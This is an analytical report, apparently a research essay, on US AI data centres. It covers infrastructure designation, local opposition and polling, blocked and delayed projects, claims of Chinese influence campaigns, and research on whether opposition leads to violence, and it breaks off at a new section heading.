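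But a new sector would need a working agency to support it, and Montgomery's testimony gives good reason to doubt that CISA could do this now. By CISA's own assessment, 40 per cent of its posts in key areas were vacant. The president's budget proposed cutting a further $707 million, and press reports suggested that the division that works with companies had lost up to 95 per cent of its staff. In 2025 the administration suspended the council that had given companies legal protection when they discussed their weaknesses with officials, and some industry leaders then cancelled meetings. CISA had planned to study how data-centre failures might spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the work stopped during the partial government shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government.

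Matt Wyckhouse, a technology executive quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), supports designation but calls it "only the starting point". Even without designation, IT-ISAC's data-centre members are in regular contact with the FBI's office in Northern Virginia, Algeier told Bloomberg Government. Restoring CISA's staff and the suspended council would probably improve information sharing more than creating a 17th sector.

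The label might also be too broad. Losing a cloud region that banks and hospitals rely on would harm the public much sooner than losing a training campus. The case for public protection is therefore much stronger for the cloud region, unless the government decides that training advanced models is itself a national-security function. Designating sites by what they do would fit the risk better than designating every large data centre.

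Designation would not settle who pays for protection, and public cost is a reasonable objection because the owners include some of the richest companies in the world. In *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, Goldenberg (2026) wants police chiefs and sheriffs to be involved in planning, with industry support for training and emergency preparation. Drone defence would add to the public cost if a rural sheriff had to buy equipment and send officers to the FBI's course to protect one campus. Supporters can reply that everyone who depends on the services benefits, and that counties can require developers to contribute as a condition of approval.

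Secrecy matters more to residents. When companies voluntarily give the government security information about critical infrastructure, federal law already shields it from public-records requests. Operators have good reason to hide the layout of their alarms, but residents need to know how much water and electricity a site will use and what its generators will emit. A government can withhold security details and still publish figures on resource use and emissions. But companies may describe ordinary planning data as sensitive, and officials wary of helping an attacker may agree.

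### Penalties for protest

Critics also worry that federal designation as a critical infrastructure sector would lead to heavier punishment for protesters. Designation would not do this directly, because trespass is mostly governed by state law and states define critical infrastructure for themselves. None of the six recommendations in Montgomery's testimony concerns trespass or protest.

The worry is still reasonable, because more than a dozen states have raised penalties for offences at critical infrastructure since 2017, largely in response to protests against oil and gas pipelines. Oklahoma's law, an early model, makes trespass at a listed facility a felony if the person meant to damage equipment or to "impede or inhibit" operations, and it allows much larger fines for organisations that conspire with offenders. Under a law like this, somebody who sat in front of a delivery entrance inside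 the fence could face a felony charge without harming anyone or breaking anything.

Whether such a law covers data centres depends on each state's wording. Some lists include telecommunications facilities, a term that may or may not cover AI data centres, and legislatures can add data centres by amending a definition. A federal designation would give legislatures an argument for doing so, and might make it easier for police to justify gathering intelligence on lawful opponents.

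Supporters of heavier penalties argue that trespassers can endanger themselves and others around high-voltage equipment, and that guards can't immediately tell a protester from a saboteur. These are good reasons for ordinary trespass laws and quick arrests, but weaker reasons for making a peaceful blockade a felony. Existing laws already punish serious attacks severely, as Pendley's sentence shows, and prosecutors in the Mesa case did not need a special offence for data centres. Such a law would therefore mainly affect people who trespass or block a gate without causing damage.

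## How large local opposition is and what it has stopped

Most opponents of data centres speak at hearings, sign petitions, sue and vote, so trespass laws do not affect them. By the middle of 2026, Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, had found 843 opposition groups in every US state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). It is harder to tell how many people agree with these groups and how many projects they have stopped.

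### What the polls found

Gallup first polled Americans about data centres on 2–18 March 2026, asking whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48 per cent were strongly opposed, 23 per cent somewhat opposed, 20 per cent somewhat in favour and 7 per cent strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

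Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, though Democrats were more likely to be strongly opposed (56 per cent, against 39 per cent of Republicans). Opposition ranged from 63 per cent in the West to 76 per cent in the Midwest. It did not differ meaningfully by age, race, education, income or whether people lived in a city or the countryside.

Gallup has published only one result, which cannot show a trend, but Heatmap, a climate news outlet, has polled registered voters twice. In August 2025 they were evenly split on having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, opposition had reached 71 per cent and support had fallen to 21 per cent (Masley, 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). A later Decision Desk poll found 69 per cent opposed (TechRadar, *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*).

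Unlike Gallup's poll, a Harvard and MIT poll cited in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) found more support (40 per cent) than opposition (32 per cent). The other 28 per cent took neither side, compared with about 2 per cent in Gallup's poll, so the pollsters probably treated undecided people differently. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if all the undecided had been opposed, opposition would have reached only 60 per cent, still below Gallup's figure. The date or the wording must have mattered too.

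All these polls measure how people feel about a hypothetical project, and most respondents have probably never had a real one proposed near their home. People who oppose a local data centre may still accept them elsewhere. Data Center Watch's first report cites a survey in which most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical about having one in their own community.

### What residents object to

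In a web survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were worried about traffic, the loss of land or other effects on local life, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. Gallup counts energy use and utility bills separately, so the share worried about electricity is probably higher than 18 per cent.

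The dispute over electricity bills is mostly about who pays for new power lines and substations. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said the utility's customers pay for these improvements rather than the developer. Whether she is right depends on how each state's regulators divide the cost, and several states are changing those rules. President Trump, who supports the construction boom, has also said "it's only fair" for the companies to pay their own costs, according to Fortune.

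Residents have some grounds for concern. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US electricity prices rose 6.9 per cent in the year to February 2026, and a Bloomberg analysis that found increases of up to 267 per cent in the worst-affected areas near data centres. Data centres are only one cause of the national rise. The article also reports that Virginia's data centres used at least 1.85 billion gallons of water in 2023, up 64 per cent from 2019. Residents usually want to know whether their own town's wells will run low, and a statewide total is little help in judging that.

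Secrecy makes these questions harder to answer. Some developers have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, and residents may not learn the terms of a project or its tax breaks until late in the process. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some states now restrict such agreements.

Jobs are the main reason people give for wanting a data centre. In Gallup's survey, 55 per cent of supporters mentioned them and 13 per cent mentioned tax revenue. Opponents doubt the economic promises, and construction jobs like those at Abilene end when the buildings are finished.

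Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* found that Republican officials tended to criticise tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats focused on the environment. Republicans made up 55 per cent of the politicians who had publicly opposed a large project in their district, but developers mostly choose Republican-leaning states, so the figure does not show that Republicans are more hostile.

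### Blocked and delayed projects

Most of the dollar figures in news coverage come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* describes 10a Labs as an AI research and red-teaming firm, meaning that it attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Data Center Watch describes its work as nonpartisan and does not judge whether the opponents are right. It also sells its detailed reports, one of them for $2,500, to readers interested in political risk, so it has a commercial reason to present that risk as large. However, its first report listed every project, so outsiders can check the total.

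That report found that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion in the two years or so to March 2025. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse permission or the developer withdraws the project in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The delay can result from a lawsuit, a temporary refusal, a long regulatory review or opposition that forces the developer to change the plans.

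One project accounts for nearly four-fifths of the $18 billion. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. Three months later it announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counts the $14 billion as blocked. The residents defeated the original plan, but the area may have lost little or no investment. The other five blocked projects were worth less than $4 billion together. One of their developers, DC Blox, returned to the same site in Virginia with a smaller building.

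The delayed total also depends on one very large project, the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court. Some of the other projects were soon approved. A $3 billion campus in Midlothian, Virginia, won approval in October 2024, three months after planners deferred it. A data centre in Santa Clara, California, got its permit after five months. Its listed value of $79 million is what the developer paid for the property.

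People who cite these totals rarely mention such details. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes a letter that cited an estimate of $45.8 billion in projects delayed or obstructed in Virginia alone. The Virginia projects that Data Center Watch listed as delayed add up to almost exactly that amount, so the figure probably comes from its first report. If so, it includes the Midlothian campus, which already had approval.

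Later reports cover more projects:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $5.0 billion (for the 13 with a known value) |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

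Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two different totals for 2025, $152 billion and $156 billion. The number of disrupted projects more than doubled between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, but their value fell by about 30 per cent. A few very large proposals can change the dollar total a lot, so the number of projects is a better guide to how far the opposition has spread. That number is also imperfect, because Data Center Watch relies partly on local media, which now cover these disputes much more closely.

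The number of opposition groups rose from 142 in the first report to 843, but the first search covered only 28 states. Data Center Watch also counts groups that oppose power plants or transmission lines, or that campaign for stricter rules, so many of the 843 may not be fighting a particular data centre. Petitions are even weaker evidence of local opposition, because people can sign them online wherever they live. One against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures on Change.org, according to TechSpot.

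Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found that 20 of the 30 protested projects it tracked, or 66 per cent, had been blocked or delayed. The figure covers only projects that already faced active opposition, not all proposed data centres. News reports have also described delayed projects as blocked. The Next Web's headline, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, presents the whole total for early 2026 as blocked projects, although the total in the article includes delayed ones.

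Counts of projects delayed by opposition are weakest on what caused the delays. Data Center Watch warned in its first report that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because projects also depend on utilities, infrastructure and the market. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, cites the energy research firm Sightline Climate, which listed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside opposition as reasons that many of the 140 data centres due in 2026 could be late. A developer who is waiting two years for a transformer may lose no time to a one-year lawsuit, but the project could still be counted as delayed by opposition.

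Sightline was tracking only nine cancelled projects in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Cancellations have since become more common. Relae separately counted 16 US projects, worth $64 billion, that community pushback stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

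This is better evidence of the opposition's power than totals that include delays, because a council vote is on record and the project is no longer going ahead. But developers withdraw for many reasons, and a refusal isn't always final. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that some companies have begun to sue over refusals, with some early success.

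### Moratoria and elections

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came closest to adopting a moratorium in the spring. Its bill would have banned large new data centres until October 2027, but the governor vetoed it because of its effect on one project, Tom's Hardware reported. Data Center Watch says the state was one House vote away from a ban.

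New York then became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul launched a year-long one on new hyperscale data centres. The state has since released guidelines for developing them. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. Hochul is a Democrat and Abbott is a Republican, so leaders in both parties have supported restrictions.

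Many local governments now act before anyone has proposed a data centre locally. Data Center Watch lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031 because of limited water. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached its neighbours. Superior, Wisconsin, paused approvals for a year when Google proposed a $2 billion site across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. These measures may deter developers, but a moratorium in a place with no proposals has not yet stopped a project, so the number of moratoria is a poor guide to how much construction the country has lost.

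Supporters of such pauses argue that a small planning office needs time to write rules on noise, water and power before it receives an application from a very large company. Opponents fear that temporary pauses will become permanent or push projects to places with weaker rules. Most of the recent pauses are officially meant to give councils time to write regulations, so a fair test will be whether they finish by the deadline.

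Voters have removed officials for supporting data centres. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, they recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million project the following month. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had backed an Amazon data centre had lost their seat by November 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that officials in more than a dozen cities and towns faced recall elections over data centres.

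Data centres also became an issue in national races. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, spent millions of dollars on advertisements calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that the issue was hurting Husted's chances.

Seventeen ballot measures about data centres advanced during the 2026 election cycle, covering issues such as zoning, noise and whether voters should approve new projects. McLaren describes the November midterms as "ruled by" such measures. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections, and a Daily Yonder analysis after the vote found that local data centres had a mixed electoral effect in rural counties. In Congress, Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee,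 called for an immediate change as party colleagues urged a national moratorium.

Data Center Watch began covering Europe, Australia and South Africa in 2026 and found campaigns there about project approvals, power demand and water use, similar to those in the United States. Its lead analyst, Miquel Vila, thinks the United States has generally been ahead of other countries.

### Whether the opposition is driven from abroad

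Some supporters of the construction boom argue that China is behind much of this opposition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that communities considering data centres were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda" (Tuquero, *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?*, PolitiFact fact-check, 2026). On 4 June, Trump rejected the idea that China was responsible (*Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*, Washington Examiner, 2026), but by September he was telling Fox News that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing".

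Sam Lyman, who wrote a report on foreign influence for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that promotes cryptocurrency, argues that China benefits if American data centre projects stall, because a shortage of chips prevents it from building as quickly as the United States. His claim is much more modest than Burgum's. He told the Washington Free Beacon, for its article *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, that Beijing uses bots, English-language propaganda and sympathetic American groups to magnify anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement".

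There is good evidence that people in China have tried to influence the debate. In June, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it thought probably originated there. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that the users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and had the chatbot produce posts criticising US data centres, while posing as Americans of various backgrounds. But the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the campaigns it found received "no authentic engagement". The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American openness, but accepted that there were "legitimate questions about data centers".

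The social network X said on 28 August that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, were posting about data centres in ways that might distort "a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about who ran the accounts or how they were tied to China.

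Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, checked X's claim by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days, so it reached far more people than the bots had.

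Linvill searched for only one hashtag and did not identify all 200 accounts, so he may have missed some that had more success. Still, his findings give no reason to think that the bots changed many minds. Several of the posts linked to ordinary local news about an electricity auction in which prices had reached the maximum allowed, and people were already complaining about their bills.

Claims about foreign money have even less support. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). The energy advocacy group Power the Future claimed in a report that the Sierra Club, a large environmental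 organisation, was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money. PolitiFact found no evidence of a formal investigation or charge, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

The strongest case for foreign funding concerns a few activist groups. Masley, who is sceptical of the wider theory, writes that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds networks of fringe American groups, and that these groups have recently paid more attention to data centres and helped block them in one or two places. Several groups named in Lyman's report denied any Chinese funding or involvement, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Even if some of the money comes from people close to Beijing, one or two projects are a small fraction of the 16 Relae counted in a single quarter.

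The timing also fits poorly with a campaign directed from China. Voters in Cascade Locks recalled their officials in 2023, and voters in Warrenton finished replacing their council in 2024, long before the bots that Linvill found. Posts that nobody read cannot explain the steep rise in opposition between Heatmap's two polls. The bots were active for a few days in January, between the polls, but bills and construction were also rising over that period. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that foreign actors exploit the debate rather than create it, and that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success".

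Richards argues that politicians and investors like the theory of foreign influence because it makes dissent easier to dismiss. That may be true of some of them, but their motives don't make the theory false, and social-media research would miss money that moves privately. In September two House Republicans asked environmental groups for information about foreign funding and influence. If the records show large payments to groups that organised successful campaigns, the case for foreign influence will be much stronger.

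## Research on whether opposition leads to violence

Opposition to local data centres rose steeply between August 2025 and May 2026, and in April 2026 somebody shot at the home of an official who had supported one. It is not yet clear whether more opposition will bring more attacks. Researchers have studied the question using a theory of grievance, a history of attacks on technology and a year of social-media monitoring, but nobody has yet measured how often opponents of data centres become violent.

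### Grievance and the accountability gap

In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, set out the most detailed theory in the CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, the US military academy. He asks whether AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has historically begun, whereas most earlier research on AI and terrorism was about how terrorists might use AI.

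He sorts the grievances into three domains. The first, the economic order, covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the electricity and water costs that fall on towns with data centres. The second, state and institutional power, covers surveillance, military uses of AI and governments' failure to regulate it, including the fear that it will cause human extinction. The third, the social and personal fabric, ranges from loneliness to the suicides that some families blame on chatbots.

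People usually direct their anger at whoever harmed them, but with AI it can be hard to tell who that is. Suppose a welfare office refuses a claim because of an algorithm designed months earlier by engineers who knew nothing about the claimant. No single person decided to refuse it. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap, and argues that it redirects anger towards people and buildings the claimant can see. A data centre is an obvious target for that anger because, as the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out, it gives an otherwise elusive system a physical location.

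The accountability gap better explains why someone with a distant grievance might attack a data centre than why its neighbours are angry. A worker whose job disappeared after several companies adopted AI may have nobody obvious to blame, whereas a resident who objects to a rezoning knows which developer applied for it and which council members voted for it.

Veilleux-Lepage describes the article as theoretical. He doesn't test his theory against a representative set of cases or predict how often or when violence will occur. He himself raises the objection that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances, yet fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory a poor forecasting tool, because a condition that hundreds of millions of people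 meet is almost no help in identifying which of them are dangerous.

### Whether attackers switch to easier targets

Veilleux-Lepage also expects substitution, in which attackers who find one target too well guarded choose an easier one that represents the same grievance. If AI executives hire more bodyguards, the risk may shift to researchers on open campuses or to the local officials who approve data centres. These officials rarely have protection, and their addresses are often public.

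The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that some of the most threatening language found in the group's monitoring was about local decisions, although most of the violent language was about data centres themselves.

Even a large number of threats against officials would not prove substitution, which requires an attacker to give up on a preferred target. Somebody furious about a rezoning may want to frighten the council member from the start. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home allegedly travelled from Texas to reach one of the best-known executives in the industry, which is the opposite of substitution. Better evidence would be a suspect's notes showing that he had considered an executive and settled for an official. Local officials may need protection whether or not the people threatening them would have preferred another target.

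### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who lectures in international relations at the University of Bath, studies a much smaller group of people who want to eradicate technology and justify violence to do it. His *A Silent Escalation* (2026) describes their shared belief that technology is a "mega-machine" of interdependent parts in which humans are only cogs. They think technology threatens people's material, ontological and existential security. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) explains these as threats to livelihoods, to social bonds and the connection with nature, and to existence itself.

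Lubrano finds these views mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. The anarchists believe technology is helping an elite turn society into a prison. The best-known eco-extremist network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. Eco-fascists belong to the far right, which Lubrano connects with attacks on 5G phone masts. He adds that some attackers, including those in the Altman and Indianapolis cases, have no ties to any particular ideology or network.

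In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams also distinguishes extremists whose main aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, from those who add hostility to technology to an existing cause. The anarchists in Berlin who denounced both fossil fuels and AI data centres are hard to place in either group, which suggests that the two overlap.

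According to Lubrano, anti-technology extremists attack executives and researchers as "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist term for violence meant to set an example. Lubrano says they attack data centres, power grids and railways because they think modern society depends on them and hope that enough damage will hasten its collapse.

A residents' group that opposes a campus because of its water use may be satisfied if the developer changes the cooling system or builds elsewhere. Neither concession would matter to somebody with the second aim, bringing down industrial society, and that person might attack a data centre whose neighbours are happy with it. Lubrano notes that much of the opposition to data centres is non-violent and concerns their social and environmental effects.

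He expects low-level sabotage to continue and describes the extremists' strategy as "bent on escalation", because attacks on people inspire imitators and attacks on infrastructure are meant to speed up a collapse. His evidence is mixed. The Individualists network claimed 48 attacks but has become less active in recent years. He also cites Europol figures showing that left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. These shares show no steady rise, but they cover many causes besides technology, and a share can fall while the number of attacks grows.

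Lubrano says there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and without one, nobody can establish whether they are increasing. Researchers have often classified even Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as an environmentalist. Calculating a trend would require reclassifying the motives in decades of cases under a single definition.

### What a year of monitoring found

The Soufan Center's monitoring of social media in the year to July 2026 comes closest to measuring hostility towards data centres. Its analysts collected posts by hand and with automated software. They used a Boolean query, which combines keywords with operators such as AND and OR, and focused on data centres rather than AI in general.

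The Soufan Center found a lot of discussion throughout the year. It surged in April 2026, and the usual volume remained higher afterwards. Most peaks followed news stories. In late May, for example, many people posted about claims that building a Meta data centre had polluted drinking water in Georgia, after Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing. The analysts think each new incident now attracts much more secondary attention than it would have earlier in the year.

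The hundreds of threatening posts, by contrast, came in bursts that died away. If general discussion settled at a higher level and threats did not, the number of threats was probably not proportional to the amount of opposition. This is weak evidence, because the Soufan Center has not published monthly counts.

It calls the threatening posts a small fraction of the total but has not published that total either, so nobody else can calculate the fraction. The missing total also makes growth hard to interpret. In November 2025 the Soufan Center said that threats of sabotage had proliferated over the past year, and in May 2026 it described violent comments as "small but growing" in number. If threatening posts doubled while all posts about data centres tripled, there would be more threats, but their share of the discussion would have fallen by a third.

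The number of posts a keyword search finds can also differ from the number of people who pose a danger, because one angry user can write 20 threats and a person planning an attack may write none. The search can't pick up private messages either.

The sample probably reflects the views of distant observers more than those of people who live beside data centres. The Soufan Center found relatively few complaints about noise and ugly buildings, and suggests that these come mainly from people directly affected. Someone in another state who jokes about burning down a campus may be less likely to do it than an angry neighbour, and such jokes are poor evidence of what the neighbours think.

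Approval of violence is another imperfect indicator. After the Indianapolis shooting, one of the most popular replies to a Heatmap reporter's post came from somebody who said they would vote to acquit the gunman. The Soufan Center cites an Emerson College poll in which 41 per cent of respondents aged 18 to 29 called the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive acceptable or somewhat acceptable. That share would amount to millions of young Americans, almost none of whom have attacked an executive. Such approval may still matter because it could encourage the rare person already considering an attack.

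### Whether more opposition means more violence

The argument that violence will grow with opposition relies on a simple calculation:

*expected attackers = number of opponents × share who become violent*

Twice as many opponents would produce twice as many attackers only if the same share of them turned violent, and that share could easily change. It could fall as a movement grows, because growth usually brings in people with milder views and because a large movement is more likely to win votes and lawsuits, which gives its members less reason to break the law. It could also rise if a few violent people gained admirers and imitators.

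The share of opponents who carry out attacks must be tiny. In Gallup's March poll, 48 per cent of Americans, or well over 100 million adults, strongly opposed a local data centre. If 100 of them carried out attacks, that would be less than one in a million. At such low rates, one person can double the annual number of attacks, and the size of the opposition is almost useless for predicting what that person will do.

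Some survey evidence supports the hypothesis that opposition can escalate into violence. GNET quotes a 2026 study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The association does not show that one causes the other, since distrust of government could increase both. Fear of technology is also different from opposition to a nearby data centre. In Gallup's survey, half of the opponents cited the resources a data centre would use.

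Support for political violence in the US does not seem to have risen with opposition to data centres. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 8,000 adults, support for political violence and willingness to take part in it were largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though slightly more people thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances. Most of the rise in opposition came later, but UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a newer preprint reporting that support for political violence had decreased by mid-2026. This counts against the idea that the backlash is making the public more violent, although a national survey could not detect a change in a few dozen people.

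ACLED, an organisation that records protests and political violence, reports in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) that demonstrations over data centres have risen sharply and that in April this "led to violence against a public official". The timing is consistent with this, but the gunman in Indianapolis remains unidentified, so nobody knows whether he had attended a demonstration or taken any interest in one. Researchers could still use ACLED's count of demonstrations, which is a better denominator than an unknown number of posts, to check whether places with more protests also have more threats and attacks.

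In the spring of 2020, as rumours spread online that 5G was connected with Covid-19, people in Britain destroyed about 90 phone masts. Veilleux-Lepage considers this the closest precedent for attacks on AI infrastructure. If he is right, the size of residents' campaigns may be a poor warning sign of violence, because the 5G attacks followed a conspiracy theory that spread within weeks rather than a series of planning disputes. He also points out that the 5G rumours were false, whereas some complaints about AI are well documented. Real harm might sustain anger for longer, but people can also prove it to a court or a regulator.

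### Hearings and votes as a means of redress

A rival hypothesis is that lawful opposition prevents violence by giving angry people a realistic chance of getting what they want. Veilleux-Lepage says the most consistent precondition for turning from grievance to violence is the belief that lawful channels are closed. He thinks AI makes this belief more likely because companies adopt the technology faster than regulators and courts can respond.

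According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026), opponents of a very large project in Imperial County, California, gathered more than 3,400 signatures, started a ballot initiative to ban data centres and tried to recall the chair of the county board. Ballot initiatives and recalls give people who lose at a hearing another lawful way to seek redress.

Historical evidence tentatively supports the redress hypothesis. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, first sought negotiation and regulation, and some began breaking machines only after these efforts repeatedly failed. Violence over mechanisation seems to have declined after later governments introduced regulation and welfare, though historians disagree about this. Parliament had also made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, so fear of punishment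 may explain part of the decline.

Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements, which Veilleux-Lepage cites, is more relevant because it concerns large, fixed energy sites. Rucht found that governments that began talking to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical movements. In 1977, French police killed one person and wounded more than 100 at a protest against the Superphénix reactor, and some activists later turned to sabotage. But governments may also have been harsher with movements that were already more militant, in which case the radicalism would partly explain the repression.

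American data-centre disputes offer only a little evidence so far. Saline Township, Michigan, where the treasurer resigned over threats, fits the redress hypothesis quite well. Residents had won the board's vote but still got the data centre after the developers sued, which gave them good reason to conclude that voting is pointless. The Indianapolis shooting came after the city approved a rezoning that opponents had been able to protest and lobby against. Supporters of the hypothesis can argue that the city had ignored residents, while sceptics can argue that lawful channels were open and did not prevent the shooting.

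Some of these channels are narrowing. Fortune (2026) reports that West Virginia passed a law in 2025 reducing local governments' zoning and regulatory powers over data centres, although New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. In Hood County, Texas, officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it. Developers have also sued Chatham County, North Carolina. If the redress hypothesis is right, such measures may speed up construction but increase the risk of violence.

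Hearings can also increase the danger to officials. A public vote identifies the people responsible, and the Soufan Center warns that local elections could become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who support data centres. Veilleux-Lepage wants humans to be clearly responsible for AI decisions, to reduce the accountability gap, but he also says that violence is more likely when people have a named target to blame. These positions are compatible if the named person is answerable to a court or to voters, because attacking that person is then not the only way to get a response. Naming officials while removing their power to refuse a project would be the worst combination, because residents would know whom to blame but persuading those officials could not change the result.

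Researchers could test the redress hypothesis by comparing threats per contested project in states that have restricted local powers with those in similar states that have not. They would need figures from before and after each law, because legislators may restrict local control where opposition is already fiercest. They would also have to count threats the same way everywhere, which nobody currently does.

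### Why both scholars warn against treating critics as extremists

Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano both take anti-technology violence seriously but warn governments against treating ordinary critics as a security threat. Veilleux-Lepage argues that if officials use the risk of violence to justify surveillance of campaigners, more people will conclude that lawful protest is useless. Lubrano thinks such surveillance would also support extremists' claim that a technological elite watches and controls everybody else.

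Lubrano adds that radical aims do not make a group violent. The Lowy Institute article gives the example of Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent means. Police who judged threats by how extreme their goals sounded would rank the group well above a person who had bought a gun to stop a single data centre.

The Counter Extremism Project argues that suspecting peaceful campaigners makes it harder to find the few people preparing an attack. Investigators also depend on tips from the public, which led them to both Seth Pendley and the alleged White House plot. People who think the police regard them as potential terrorists may be less willing to report what they know.

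Nobody has tested the backlash prediction on data-centre opponents, and it relies on much the same history as the redress hypothesis. But surveillance of residents' groups would have doubtful benefits even if no backlash followed, because no documented attacker has a known tie to such a group.

One of Veilleux-Lepage's recommendations is in tension with his warning. He advises counter-terrorism agencies to track the grievance itself, including language about displacement and accountability, because attackers may not belong to any known movement. That would also cover a resident who tells a county board that AI is taking local jobs and that nobody will be held accountable. The Counter Extremism Project suggests narrower signs, none of which this resident would show: a specific target, reconnaissance, the capability to attack it and movement towards action.

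## How operators, investors and insurers treat opposition as a risk

Developers have to plan for local opposition whether or not it turns violent, because a council vote can end a project. Their lawyers, lenders and security advisers all call opposition a risk, but they don't all mean the same thing. A lawyer drafting a notice to investors means financial loss, while a security consultant may discuss the same campaign alongside arson and gunfire.

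### What a risk factor is

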